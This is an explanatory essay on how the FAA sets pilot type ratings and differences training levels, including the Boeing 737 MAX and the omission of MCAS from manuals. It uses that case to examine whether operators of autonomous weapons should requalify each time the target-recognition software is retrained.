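# Aircraft type ratings, differences training and the 737 MAX as a precedent for qualifying operators of retrained weapon software

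## What is a type rating, and what would its equivalent for weapon software be?

A type rating is a permanent endorsement on a pilot's certificate that allows the holder to command one type of aircraft, such as the Boeing 737. Aviation authorities grant it after a training course and a practical test. Because manufacturers keep changing their aircraft, the authorities also decide how much more training a qualified pilot needs before flying each new version. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes that decision.

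The Boeing 737 MAX went through this process in the 2010s while its manuals and pilot training left out a flight-control function called MCAS. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Some weapons recognise targets with software that developers train on data and can replace far more often than Boeing replaces an airliner. Armed forces now have to make a similar decision about whether to let a soldier who qualified on version 4 of that software use version 5.

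### Approving the aircraft and approving the pilot

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs and pilots separately. It approves a design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that changes the design applies to amend that certificate, and an outside company that wants to modify the aircraft applies for a supplemental type certificate.

A type rating is an approval of the pilot. *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), the FAA's guidance on the subject, describes it as a "one-time, permanent endorsement" showing that the pilot has completed the appropriate training and testing. Many pilots never need one. US rules require a type rating for the pilot in command of a large aircraft, a turbojet, a powered-lift aircraft (one that rises vertically and then flies on its wings) or any other aircraft the FAA specifies when it certifies the design.

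A design change connects the two approvals. An application for a new or amended type certificate typically leads to an evaluation by a Flight Standardization Board, a group of FAA staff who decide which rating the aircraft requires and set the minimum extra training for pilots moving from an earlier version. A change to the machine therefore leads more or less automatically to a decision about the people who operate it. It would be more important for a weapons scheme to copy that link than to copy the rating itself.

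What a rating covers depends on what counts as the same type, and US regulations define the word differently for pilots and for aircraft. For pilots, title 14, section 1.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the compiled rules of US federal agencies, defines a type as a specific make and basic model, "including modifications thereto that do not change its handling or flight characteristics". For aircraft certification, a type is a set of aircraft "similar in design". The Boeing 747-400, for example, has the same type certificate as the older 747s, but its pilots need a separate rating because Boeing redesigned the flight deck for two people and removed the flight engineer's station.

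A variant is a version of an aircraft that differs from another version of the same type. (The FAA's guidance uses the term "variation".) Differences training is the training a pilot qualified on one variant needs before doing the same job on another, if the FAA finds that any is necessary. To determine this, the board compares a "base" aircraft, which pilots already know, with a "candidate". It grades the differences from A, which a pilot can learn by reading, up to E. Two aircraft on one type certificate share a pilot rating if the training difference between them is no greater than level D.

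When an airline pilot needs differences training, the regulations start from the full initial course for the type, and the FAA then removes the subjects and manoeuvres it finds unnecessary. Any shorter course therefore needs a finding to support it. If a military instead let operators carry on unless somebody showed a reason for more training, its scheme would be quite different, even if it used the same terms.

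### When software hides a change in handling

The regulation's definition of a pilot's type dates from the 1960s, and its examples are the DC-7, the Lockheed 1049 and the F-27, all propeller airliners of the 1950s. In aircraft like those, pilots could feel the effect of a new engine or a longer wing through the controls, so a test pilot could tell whether a modified aircraft handled differently by flying it.

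Software weakens that connection. Suppose a manufacturer fits larger engines, and the nose now tends to rise more readily when the aircraft is already flying at a steep angle to the airflow. Engineers can write a function that moves a control surface at those moments, so that the aircraft feels to the pilot roughly like the old one. The modification then hardly changes the handling or flight characteristics unless the function is off.

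The definitions in the FAA guidance, which the agency revised after the MAX crashes, don't quite resolve this. Flight characteristics are those "perceivable by a pilot" that relate to the "natural response" of the aircraft. But the natural response is how the aircraft behaves without software correction, and the pilot perceives the corrected behavior. Handling characteristics concern how the aircraft responds to "pilot-initiated" inputs to the primary control surfaces, such as the elevator and rudder. Read literally, that definition excludes MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer without a command from the pilot.

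There is a good safety argument for software that makes a new variant handle like an older one, and the FAA wants manufacturers to design common characteristics into related aircraft. A pilot who moves between two aircraft that respond alike has fewer habits to unlearn. But if the software fails, or acts on a false sensor reading, the pilot has to fly an aircraft that behaves like neither variant in normal operation. Whether the pilot copes may depend on knowing that the software exists. A test of how the aircraft normally handles will not show that pilots need this knowledge.

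### Software that developers retrain

Most software, including MCAS, consists of instructions that people wrote. An engineer can compare the new version with the old one and find the lines that changed. Some weapon software also contains a model, whose behaviour comes from data.

A program that labels the vehicles in a drone's camera images can be built as a function f(x, w), where x is the image and w is a list of numbers called weights, often millions of them. The function uses multiplication and addition to turn the image into a score for each label. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the scores are useless. Developers set the weights using many images that people have already labelled, rather than by writing down what a tank looks like. Their training procedure measures the error on a batch of these images, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats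 this many thousands of times to produce the final weights, which are what the model has "learned".

Retraining means running that procedure again with new data. For example, an enemy might start welding metal cages onto its tanks, causing the old model to miss them. The developers add pictures of caged tanks to the training data and produce new weights, so version 4, f(x, w₄), becomes version 5, f(x, w₅). The code for f, the screen, the buttons and the manual may all be identical, but the weights are different, and no one can read them the way an engineer reads code. Version 5 will probably do better on caged tanks, but it may also mislabel something that version 4 got right in scenes unrelated to cages.

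Version-specific qualification, a rule that operators may use only the versions for which they have qualified, requires models whose weights are frozen, or at least stay fixed between known dates. If developers freeze a model before release, every copy of version 5 gives the same answer to the same image until somebody installs version 6, though its accuracy can still fall as the enemy and the weather change. If a model instead keeps learning in use, two drones that left the factory with identical weights would have different weights after a month over different terrain. "Version 5" would then refer to more than one model, and an examiner could qualify operators only on a frozen snapshot.

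US policy already encourages frequent replacement of weapon software. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires tests to confirm that the autonomy algorithms of AI-equipped weapons "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". The directive does not mention retraining or distinguish frozen models from models that keep learning, but retraining is the obvious way to meet that requirement. The department also wants this speed for safety, so that it can correct unintended behaviour that appears after a weapon enters service.

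### Who operates an autonomous weapon, and what they need to know

The same directive gives the standard American definitions. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some of these systems are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group is something like one particular formation of tanks, so "tanks of this model" is too broad.

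The first of these definitions depends on what the weapon can do and the semi-autonomous one on what its owners intend it to do, so the same weapon could fit either. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that some weapons capable of fully autonomous operation count as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. The operator's training and habits do much to keep such a weapon in the semi-autonomous category.

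The directive defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", which leaves unclear who would need to qualify. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a small piloted drone as the work of three to six people: a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer preparing the payload and a commander who decides on the strike. The paper also argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that picks targets and directs many drones at once, as well as the munition. If the Pentagon accepted that, the people who need to qualify would include command-post staff who never handle a drone.

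These definitions may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

What an operator needs to know about the model depends on the category of weapon. In a semi-autonomous weapon, the model may draw a box around a vehicle on a screen and leave the operator to decide whether the box is right, so the operator needs to know when it tends to be wrong. The operator of a fully autonomous weapon makes the main decision earlier, when choosing where and when to activate it, and so has to predict what the model will select in a place that is new to it. The operator of a supervised autonomous weapon also has to notice a mistake in time to stop it. In every category, retraining can make the operator's knowledge out of date without visibly changing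 the display.

### From version 4 to version 5

The natural way to apply the aviation terms is to treat the weapon system as the type and each software release as a variant. The operator would hold one lasting qualification on the weapon, as a pilot holds a type rating, and each new release would require a decision on whether operators need differences training. The Pentagon has a rough counterpart for reviewing the weapon itself. Its directive uses the word "variant" for a version of an approved autonomous weapon that may need a new senior review if its algorithms have changed substantially.

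The pilot's side is harder to translate, because a target-recognition model has no handling in the ordinary sense. The closest equivalent is probably its behaviour: what it marks as a target, how much confidence it assigns in different conditions, and when it returns a decision to a person. Developers retrain a model to change its behaviour, so if behaviour counts as handling, a strict reading of the 14 CFR 1.1 definition would mean that every retraining takes the weapon out of the type on which its operators qualified. A unit could then have to stop using the weapon because of an improvement on night-time images that its operators would barely notice. If handling means only the controls and the display, no retraining would change the type, and operators could be left unaware of a change in the weapon's behaviour, as pilots were with the 737 MAX's hidden flight-control function.

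Elsewhere, the FAA guidance offers a more usable test when it describes the differences an airline has to manage within its fleet as those that affect "pilot knowledge, skills, or abilities". On that test, version 5 calls for requalification if a competent operator of version 4 would need to do something differently, such as distrust a label they used to trust or keep the weapon out of a kind of terrain where it used to work. The need for the scheme then depends largely on a factual question, which is whether retraining mostly brings small, general improvements or changes a pattern of errors that operators rely on. The scheme also requires a way to find out which has happened before the new version reaches the field, and it is far from obvious that this is possible when the software is a list of millions of weights.

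The idea of qualifying weapon operators for each software version comes by analogy from aviation practice, not from a named proposal for weapons, though one may exist. The nearest provisions in recent American initiatives apply either to the machine or to personnel in general. Senator Mark Kelly's bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would require the Pentagon's head of operational testing to certify an autonomous weapon before fielding, including retests after "any significant software update". The certification clause does not require operators to be re-examined after such an update, although that would be a small extension.

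The Senate Armed Services Committee included substantial parts of that bill in its draft defence authorisation act in June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's text would require means of human supervision and intervention, records of how a system selected its targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. Its one provision about personnel orders a study of how the use of AI affects the retention of essential military skills. That study would address skills fading in general, which is a different problem from an operator's accurate knowledge of version 4 becoming false.

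White House policy is similar. NSPM-11 orders a curriculum to teach national security personnel the capabilities and limitations of current AI. It also calls for contracts or other means to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system on which forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. The approval requirement could help a version-specific scheme, because an official would have to review a material update before its release. However, the memorandum does not require a check of operators at that point.

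The military is meanwhile deciding who these operators will be. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 4 December as the date for directing the services on "career fields and ratings for robotics". "Ratings" here presumably has its Navy meaning of enlisted sailors' occupations. Such a rating would make someone a robotics specialist without specifying which versions of the software they may use.

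## How does the FAA decide how much training a new variant needs?

Section 121.418(a) of the US aviation rules makes the full initial course the default for differences training, so a manufacturer that wants its customers' pilots to switch after a short computer lesson needs the FAA to find that less training is enough. The Flight Standardization Board evaluates the aircraft largely to supply that finding.

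The FAA first described the board's procedure on 13 May 1991 in an advisory circular, AC 120-53. It has revised the circular several times, most recently in September 2025, when AC 120-53C replaced AC 120-53B. The 1991 text used "variant" and "related aircraft" interchangeably. The FAA's *Proposed Advisory Circular No. 120-53A, Crew Qualification and Pilot Type Rating Requirements* (2007) dropped "variant" because this had confused people.

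The circular is guidance, so a manufacturer can propose another way of meeting the rules. The board publishes its conclusions in a report on the aircraft, and the FAA inspector responsible for an airline relies on that report when approving the airline's training. The FAA's *Guidance for Conducting and Use of Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2008) required inspectors to get authorization from headquarters before approving anything outside the board's recommendations.

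### Levels A to E

The board gives each difference two grades from A to E, one for training and one for checking (testing the pilot afterwards). Each grade represents the least demanding method that is sufficient. The board doesn't grade a difference that affects neither flight safety nor the knowledge, skills and abilities a pilot needs.

| Level | Minimum training | When it fits | Minimum check |
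|---|---|---|---|
| A | Self-instruction from a manual revision, bulletin or handout | Pilots already understand the system, or the difference is minor or obvious | None at the time |
| B | A lecture, video or computer tutorial | The systems work alike, but pilots have to understand the difference | Oral or written exam, or a computer self-test |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces individual systems, such as a cockpit procedures trainer | Pilots need skill at a particular task or system | Tasks on a device of the same kind |
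| D | Practice in real time on a device that can fly manoeuvres | Pilots have to use several connected skills at once | Flight scenarios on a device of the same kind |
| E | A high-grade full flight simulator, or the aircraft | Differences are large, usually because the handling differs significantly | Full proficiency check in the simulator or aircraft |

The biggest step is from Level B to Level C. At Levels A and B, the FAA assumes pilots only need to know about the difference, but at Level C it assumes that knowledge alone won't be enough. One FAA example of a Level B difference is between the hydraulic systems of the Boeing 757-200 and 767-200. The agency also assigned Level B to the change from the previous 737 to the MAX. A new flight management system, the computer crews use to plan and follow their route, can be a Level C difference because pilots have to practise entering and changing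 information on it.

Training and checking levels can differ. The board can require Level C training but only a Level B check, which it writes as C/B. An airline may always use a more capable device than the level requires. It may also add simpler methods, but they can't replace the required one.

Only a Level E training difference can lead to a separate type rating. But the FAA may require Level E training for some equipment, such as a head-up display (a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight), without creating a new rating.

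The Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ACT ARC), in which industry and the FAA work on training policy, has criticised that exception as inconsistent with the general rule. It also pointed out that the FAA defines Levels A and B by a teaching method and Levels C and D by a device. The criticism seems fair, since an airline can learn from a grade of C which equipment to use, but much less about what its pilots should be able to do after training. A military that adopted these levels would still have to specify the skill each one is meant to teach.

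### The condition on Level A

Level A requires the least training and is the easiest level to misuse. The FAA limits it to a few kinds of change. One is a new version of something the pilot has already shown an ability to use, such as an updated engine. Another is a change that is obvious and easy to accommodate, such as a radio panel in a new place or a temperature limit printed on a placard. A third is a change that involves little or no difference in procedure and does not harm safety if the pilot never reads the information or forgets it. The FAA's examples are an engine mount that lets through more vibration during descent and logo lights whose use is optional.

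The condition about forgetting requires the flight to be safe even if the training has failed completely. This makes sense at Level A, because nobody checks at the time whether the pilot opened the bulletin, though the subject should come up in a later routine check. The FAA also writes that at Level A "understanding and compliance can be assumed" once the pilot has the information. If that were reliably true, the condition would be unnecessary. It is much safer to rely on the condition than on that assumption.

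The FAA does not make it entirely clear when the condition about forgetting applies. In the body of the circular, it describes the situations as if they were alternatives, but in the summary table it lists four conditions for Level A, including this one, without saying whether a difference has to meet all of them. If one is enough, a manufacturer could put a change at Level A simply because it is a new version of a familiar system, even if a pilot who missed the bulletin would be in danger.

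Almost any software update fits that description, including version 5 of a target-recognition program. A release note would be enough under the looser reading, but under the stricter one it would be enough only if an operator who deleted it unread would be no more likely to attack the wrong vehicle. The stricter reading is better for any change that people wouldn't notice just by using the equipment. A relocated radio panel is not such a change, because a pilot who forgets about the move will notice it when reaching for the panel.

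### Taking a candidate through the tests

The manufacturer begins by naming the base aircraft and the candidate aircraft. It submits a preliminary list of differences, a proposed level for each and a plan for testing them. Then, before anyone flies, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on the tests, the qualifications of the pilots who will take them and how to interpret the possible results. Agreeing in advance makes it harder to change the standard afterwards.

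The board evaluates many changes by analysis, without a flight test. It can do this when a change doesn't affect handling, makes no significant difference to systems or procedures, and needs no more than Level B training. The FAA's typical examples include higher operating weights, minor avionics upgrades and conversions of passenger aircraft into freighters. According to a draft revision of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* on the Boeing 737, the board used analysis in 2018 for a freighter conversion of the 737-800 and in 2021 for the 737-8200, a version of the MAX.

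For a flight test, the FAA chooses pilots who have experience in the base aircraft but no training on the candidate. They may fly the aircraft or, if the board accepts it, a full flight simulator. A safety pilot from the manufacturer may run checklists and set up systems, but may not help with anything that affects the handling comparison.

If the manufacturer thinks a lecture will be enough, it proposes **T1**, the test of functional equivalence. Each pilot flies a check in the base aircraft, which gives the board a baseline, and then a check on the differences in the candidate. If the pilots pass, the board assigns Level A or B, and the candidate gets the same rating as the base aircraft or one in common with it. If they fail, the board can't assign A or B unless it allows a retest. The manufacturer usually has to go on to T2 and T3, though it can ask for credit for the items the pilots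 passed.

A manufacturer that expects to need more than Level B can skip T1 and start with **T2**, which compares handling. The pilots, still untrained on the candidate, fly selected normal and non-normal manoeuvres in the base aircraft and then in the candidate. If their existing habits are good enough to fly the candidate acceptably, the two aircraft are sufficiently alike, and the evaluation can move on to T3 with Levels B, C and D available. The board also considers how much harder the manoeuvres were in the candidate.

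A variant fails T2 if its handling differs in a major way during a critical phase of flight, or in many smaller ways that call for training in a simulator or aircraft. The board then assigns Level E, the FAA creates a separate type rating, and the next test is T5. The manufacturer can still use the T2 data to argue for a shortened course for pilots coming from the base aircraft. The board's chair may accept T2 based on analysis, without a flight, if existing data show that handling hasn't changed significantly.

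**T3** evaluates the training. The pilots take the manufacturer's proposed differences course, then a check on what they learned. They then do line-oriented flying, which imitates ordinary airline work with typical weather, routes, airports and air traffic control. The FAA includes the line-oriented flying because a check samples only some of a pilot's knowledge, in an artificial setting. When choosing scenarios, the board is supposed to consider how likely a failure is, what it could lead to and how soon the pilots would notice and correct it.

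If the pilots pass both phases, the board sets the training and checking levels at B, C or D. If they fail because the course was poor, the manufacturer can revise it and try again with different pilots. After a failure, the level can stay the same or rise, but it doesn't normally drop. If pilots fail at Level C, for example, the next pass may be at C or D, and a failure at D can lead to D or E. The board may assign Level E if pilots repeatedly fail at D, or if they need something close to the full course for a new type.

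**T5** is for a new type, or for a candidate aircraft that has failed T2 or T3. The test pilots take the whole proposed course, then a full proficiency check and, where applicable, line-oriented flying. They may train in a simulator, but the rating test for a new type requires an aircraft. There is no level above E, so after a failure the manufacturer has to improve the course or the training devices.

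Two more tests, T4 and T6, have narrower purposes. Manufacturers use T4 to seek a less demanding schedule for staying in practice on particular systems or manoeuvres. T6 determines whether takeoffs and landings in one aircraft can count towards the recent experience a pilot needs in another. In that test, pilots with no training on the candidate aircraft make at least three takeoffs and landings in it without the autopilot.

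### The tests on the 737

For the 737 MAX, the FAA ran T2 and T3 in July and August 2016 to evaluate the differences course from the 737-800 to the 737-8, the first MAX. In March 2017 it ran T5 on the initial course for pilots not coming from another 737. That September it ran T3 again in the opposite direction, from the 737-8 to the 737-800, and used T1 to compare the 737-8 with the longer 737-9.

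The board repeated T3 in reverse because a difference can be harder to learn in one direction than the other. A pilot who moves to an older aircraft may lose an alert that the newer one provided. The same would apply to a unit that had to go back from version 5 of its weapon software to version 4.

In March 2019 the board applied the same tests to software. It first repeated the T2 comparison between the 737-800 and the 737-8, with version P11.1 in the MAX's flight control computer, and obtained the same result as in 2016. It then used T1 to compare P11.1 with a newer version, P12.1, and found them functionally equivalent in handling and pilot training. In September 2020 it evaluated another version, P12.1.2, along with revised emergency checklists and new training.

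The FAA treated two software versions on the same aircraft as a base and a candidate, and asked whether a pilot trained on one could operate the other. This is the closest the 737 record comes to version-specific qualification, so aviation has some precedent for making a separate decision about each software version. But engineers could compare the instructions in these versions, and the board had only a few versions to evaluate.

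### How one row sets the level for the whole variant

The board records its results in two kinds of table. A differences table has a row for each design feature or manoeuvre that differs between two aircraft. Each row shows whether the difference affects flight characteristics or procedures, and gives the levels for training and checking. A Master Differences Requirements (MDR) table is a grid with base aircraft along the top and candidates down the side. Each cell summarises the comparison between two aircraft as a pair of letters.

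Take a cell that reads C/B. Four rows from the FAA's sample differences tables would produce it:

| Difference from the base aircraft | Training | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Flight director bars, which guide the pilot's steering, start at 12° instead of 8° on a go-around | A | A |
| New audio system | B | A |
| Crew tunes the radios through a different control unit | C | A |
| Optional alert when the autopilot reaches the limit of its control | B | B |

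The cell combines the highest training level and the highest checking level from any row. Here the C for training comes from the radios and the B for checking comes from the autopilot alert, so no single row in this table is rated C/B. If the manufacturer then added a speedbrake that pilots can set to intermediate positions, which the FAA's sample table rates D/D, the cell would become D/D even though the other four differences hadn't changed.

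A pilot who can learn to tune the radios only by practising on a device needs that device even if the other three changes are trivial, so averaging the changes would make no sense. But the airline doesn't have to teach everything on the device, and can still explain the flight director bars in a handout.

The rule does not account for the number of differences, which is a weakness. A draft revision of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* on the Boeing 767 contains a differences table for pilots who come from the 757. The table's design section has 23 rows, 21 at B/B and two at A/A. The resulting cell is B/B, as it would be if only one of the 21 existed. Most people would find 21 unfamiliar things harder to keep in mind than one, particularly in an emergency that involves several of them.

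The current circular partly addresses this. The FAA tells the board to consider whether differences "individually or in aggregate" call for more than Level D. It also wants the base aircraft chosen to show the total change over the life of the design. Otherwise a manufacturer could compare each variant only with the one before it, and a series of small Level B changes could leave pilots flying an aircraft very different from the one they originally learned. Frequent software releases would make this problem worse. An operator who trained on version 4 and returns from leave to version 9 needs a comparison of those two versions, which the five notes issued in between may not provide.

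The grid can show such a comparison if someone has made it. In the FAA's 767 table, 23 of the 48 cells that pair different aircraft are marked "not evaluated". Ten versions of a weapon's software would make 90 pairs, counting each direction separately.

Notes to the table can also change a level depending on how an airline uses its aircraft. Many of the B/B cells assume that the airline operates both aircraft under equivalent policies. If it taxis on a single engine in only one of them, for example, pilots may need C/B instead. The level for a weapon would presumably also depend on both the weapon and how a unit uses it, so a unit that uses it against ships might need a different level from one that uses it in towns.

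### Level D for the 767-400

The 767-400ER is on the same type certificate as the older 767s, and its pilots hold the same B-767 rating. The FAA still required Level D training for the differences between it and the 767-200 and 767-300 (D/C in the MDR table). The FAA attributed this to differences in the flight deck, such as the visual displays and the positions of switches.

Pilots needed the training mainly because they had to relearn where to look and where to reach, and to practise that while flying in real time. Differences in handling had little to do with it, so two aircraft can behave alike in the air and still require a good deal of training.

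The FAA's 767 report lets airlines choose from seven versions of the differences course, which take between 9.5 and 13.5 hours in training devices. In one of the longer versions, a pilot has eight hours of lessons, a 1.5-hour check and a four-hour simulated airline flight, all in a Level 6 device, the least capable that the FAA accepts for Level D training. The pilot then has to make three supervised flights in the aircraft, unless the airline holds the same sessions in a full flight simulator. Pilots who fly the 767-400 alongside other 767s also have to complete at least two flights in each cockpit layout every 90 days, in the aircraft or an approved simulator.

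Moving from the 757 to the 767-200 requires only B/B, although the two have separate type certificates and separate ratings. Boeing gave them similar cockpits, and the FAA found that they had enough in common for this level. A pilot can therefore need less training to move between two certified types than between two versions of one type. A weapons scheme that set training by version number, with a lesson for 5.0 and a release note for 5.1, would similarly overlook the possibility that 5.1 needs more training than 5.0.

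### Differences that nobody lists

The manufacturer takes part in almost every step of this procedure. It names the base aircraft, lists the differences, proposes their levels, writes the training course and suggests which tests to run. The board can reject any of this and set stricter requirements, but it starts from the manufacturer's account of what has changed. The FAA records in the standard heading for a differences table that the manufacturer proposed the table and the board validated it.

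It makes sense to work this way because the people who designed the aircraft know what they changed, and a small group of FAA staff could hardly reconstruct thousands of engineering decisions. But the manufacturer also has a commercial interest in a short list of differences and low training levels. Simulator time costs its customers money, and a variant that needs little new training is easier to sell to an airline that already flies the older one.

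If a difference is missing from the list, it has no row in the differences table, so it can't raise the level in the MDR table. The manufacturer is also unlikely to cover it in the course. The T1 check covers the differences the manufacturer has identified, and the T3 check follows the proposed training. Pilots can therefore pass every check, with accurate results, without anyone having examined the missing difference.

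T2 and line-oriented flying might reveal an unlisted change by accident. The board checks that the T2 manoeuvres cover the critical aspects of handling, and the change might show up in one of them. Line-oriented flying is more open-ended, but a function that acts only when a sensor fails, or only in a rare part of the flight envelope, will do nothing during a normal trip in typical weather. Somebody has to set up the right conditions to see it, and the people choosing the scenarios have no reason to do so if they don't know that the function exists.

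The format of the tables makes an omission hard to spot. The board leaves out features that are the same on both aircraft, so a missing row may mean that nothing changed or that nobody mentioned the change. In its 2007 proposal, the FAA deliberately shifted the emphasis from documenting what two aircraft have in common to documenting how they differ, and its 2008 edition removed a set of "master common requirements" for lack of practical use. A long list of identical parts would be tedious, but without one the training decision depends on the list of differences being complete.

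Until 2016, the FAA's circular relied on tables of operator difference requirements, which list the differences between aircraft system by system. The FAA's *Guidance for Conducting and Use of Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2016) removed references to these tables and introduced the present differences tables. ACT ARC's *Revisions to the Flight Standardization Board Report Template* (2019) objected that the manufacturers' tables contained significantly more data than the FAA's, and asked the FAA to at least refer to the manufacturers' tables in its reports. An airline that reads only the board's report may therefore see less data than the manufacturer has recorded.

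The FAA gives other people a chance to notice gaps by circulating the board's proposals to operators, pilots' associations and its own engineers and test pilots. It can also revise a level after experience in service. The 2025 edition asks manufacturers for any data behind a judgement that a design feature has no effect on training and, because of the MAX, includes clauses about systems that act without a command from the crew. A reviewer outside the company can object if the level for a difference listed in the table looks too low, but can object to an omitted difference only after learning about it from another source.

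## How was MCAS left out of pilots' manuals and training?

The FAA staff who decided on pilot training for the 737 MAX knew about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). They agreed to leave it out of the manual after Boeing said crews would almost never encounter it. That description was already out of date, but the FAA staff didn't find out until after the first crash.

Much of the evidence comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Their judgements are harsh and made in hindsight, but they quote internal emails at length, along with some of Boeing's replies, so readers can often check the judgements against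 the evidence.

### Why the MAX needed MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new airliner in response. It decided to put larger, more efficient engines on its existing 737, the Next Generation (NG). The 737 dates from the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted bags into the hold by hand, so it sits close to the ground. The NG's engines cleared the runway by 17 inches, compared with 29 for the Boeing 757. That left little room for larger engines, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up.

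This changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, which is roughly the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the nose was already high, engine thrust pushed it higher, towards a stall, where the wings lose lift. The control column should also resist a pilot's pull smoothly, but on the MAX the resistance slackened in the wind-up turn, a manoeuvre at a high angle of attack that the FAA requires for certification. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found they didn't solve the problem, and turned to software.

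MCAS brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It did this when a sensor near the nose measured an angle of attack above a threshold while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It could do this repeatedly if the reading stayed high, and any movements the pilots didn't fully reverse added up.

The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time and switched sides from flight to flight. One bad sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly when the real angle was safe. The sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and jetways can hit them. In FAA data, CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

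In its first design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds, in manoeuvres well outside ordinary airline flying. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because slower air exerts less force on the stabilizer, so it has to move further to have the same effect. A faulty sensor could now make MCAS push the nose down much harder, including during the climb after takeoff.

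### The tanker's more cautious version

Boeing had already built an MCAS for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker based on the 767. The House committee, drawing on press reports and an Air Force factsheet, describes a much more cautious design. The tanker's MCAS used at least two angle-of-attack sensors. It could move the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power to lower the nose, so a pilot could counteract it more easily. Pilots could also deactivate it by pulling back on the stick, whereas on the MAX they had to carry out an emergency procedure to cut off the stabilizer's electric motor.

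The company therefore knew how to build a safer version, although the committee's account doesn't explain why Boeing left these protections off the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators that examined the certification, concluded that Boeing should have presented the MAX's version as new because it differed enough from the tanker's. Anyone who knew only the tanker's MCAS would have misunderstood what the system of the same name could do on the MAX.

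### A training level chosen in advance

Long before the FAA evaluated the MAX, Boeing had decided that it wanted pilot training to go no higher than Level B, the highest level that pilots can complete without a training device. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that this "was a design objective". Boeing staff judged proposed features partly by whether they might raise the training level. The committee found that this discouraged Boeing from adding some safety features, including a synthetic airspeed indicator, which might have led to a simulator requirement.

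In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US airline to order the MAX. Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for every MAX delivered if the airline's pilots couldn't fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably "due to any reason". If the FAA required a simulator or more than 10 hours of training, Boeing would also reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond the first 10 hours.

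The House committee calculates that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under this contract. That figure appears to include all 395 MAXs that Southwest had received, ordered or taken an option on by October 2019. It also assumes that requiring a simulator would have triggered the $1 million payments, but as the committee describes the contract, they depended on whether pilots could fly both aircraft interchangeably, which is a slightly different condition. The cost could have been much lower and still have given Boeing a strong reason to avoid simulators.

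Airlines also had a practical reason, because as late as January 2020 there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world. American Airlines had one for its 4,200 737 pilots. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, warned the programme's leaders in February 2015 that anything above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for early customers because of the shortage. He was responsible for dealing with the FAA on training, and had told a colleague two months earlier that he would be blamed if Boeing lost Level B.

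By then Boeing had told the public, in a July 2014 press release, that NG pilots would not need a simulator course for the MAX. Boeing didn't mention that the FAA had yet to decide this, and the agency took another two years to do so.

### Presenting MCAS as part of an older system

Boeing at first considered a cockpit light to warn pilots if MCAS failed to activate, and a design memo from November 2012 includes a mock-up. Boeing later dropped the separate light, reasoning that the warning light for the speed trim system would cover MCAS too. Speed trim was an older 737 function that also moved the stabilizer automatically. A separate light would have made MCAS much harder to leave out of the manual, since pilots would have wanted to know what the label meant.

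In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss the name MCAS. One of them had logged the problem in a company database, writing that "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because Boeing and the airlines would have to change manuals and training. The suggested solution was to look into dropping the name and treating the function as a revision of speed trim.

The group settled on a compromise, which an employee summarised in an email on 7 June. If Boeing emphasised that MCAS was a new function, there might be "greater certification and training impact", so staff would keep using the name internally but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. They checked the plan with an authorized representative (a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf), who agreed to it. They also made sure a presentation to Europe's aviation regulator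 would give the same description.

Boeing denies hiding anything. Its lawyer wrote to the House committee in September 2020 that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS, referring to it by name and calling it "new". The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS and sometimes described it as new. Describing MCAS as part of speed trim was also technically correct. No senior executives attended the 2013 meeting.

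But the employees chose the description to avoid extra training and certification work. The minutes that the committee quotes contain nothing about whether it would help a pilot or a regulator. The description seems to have worked. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that because Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions, the FAA did not review it in more detail.

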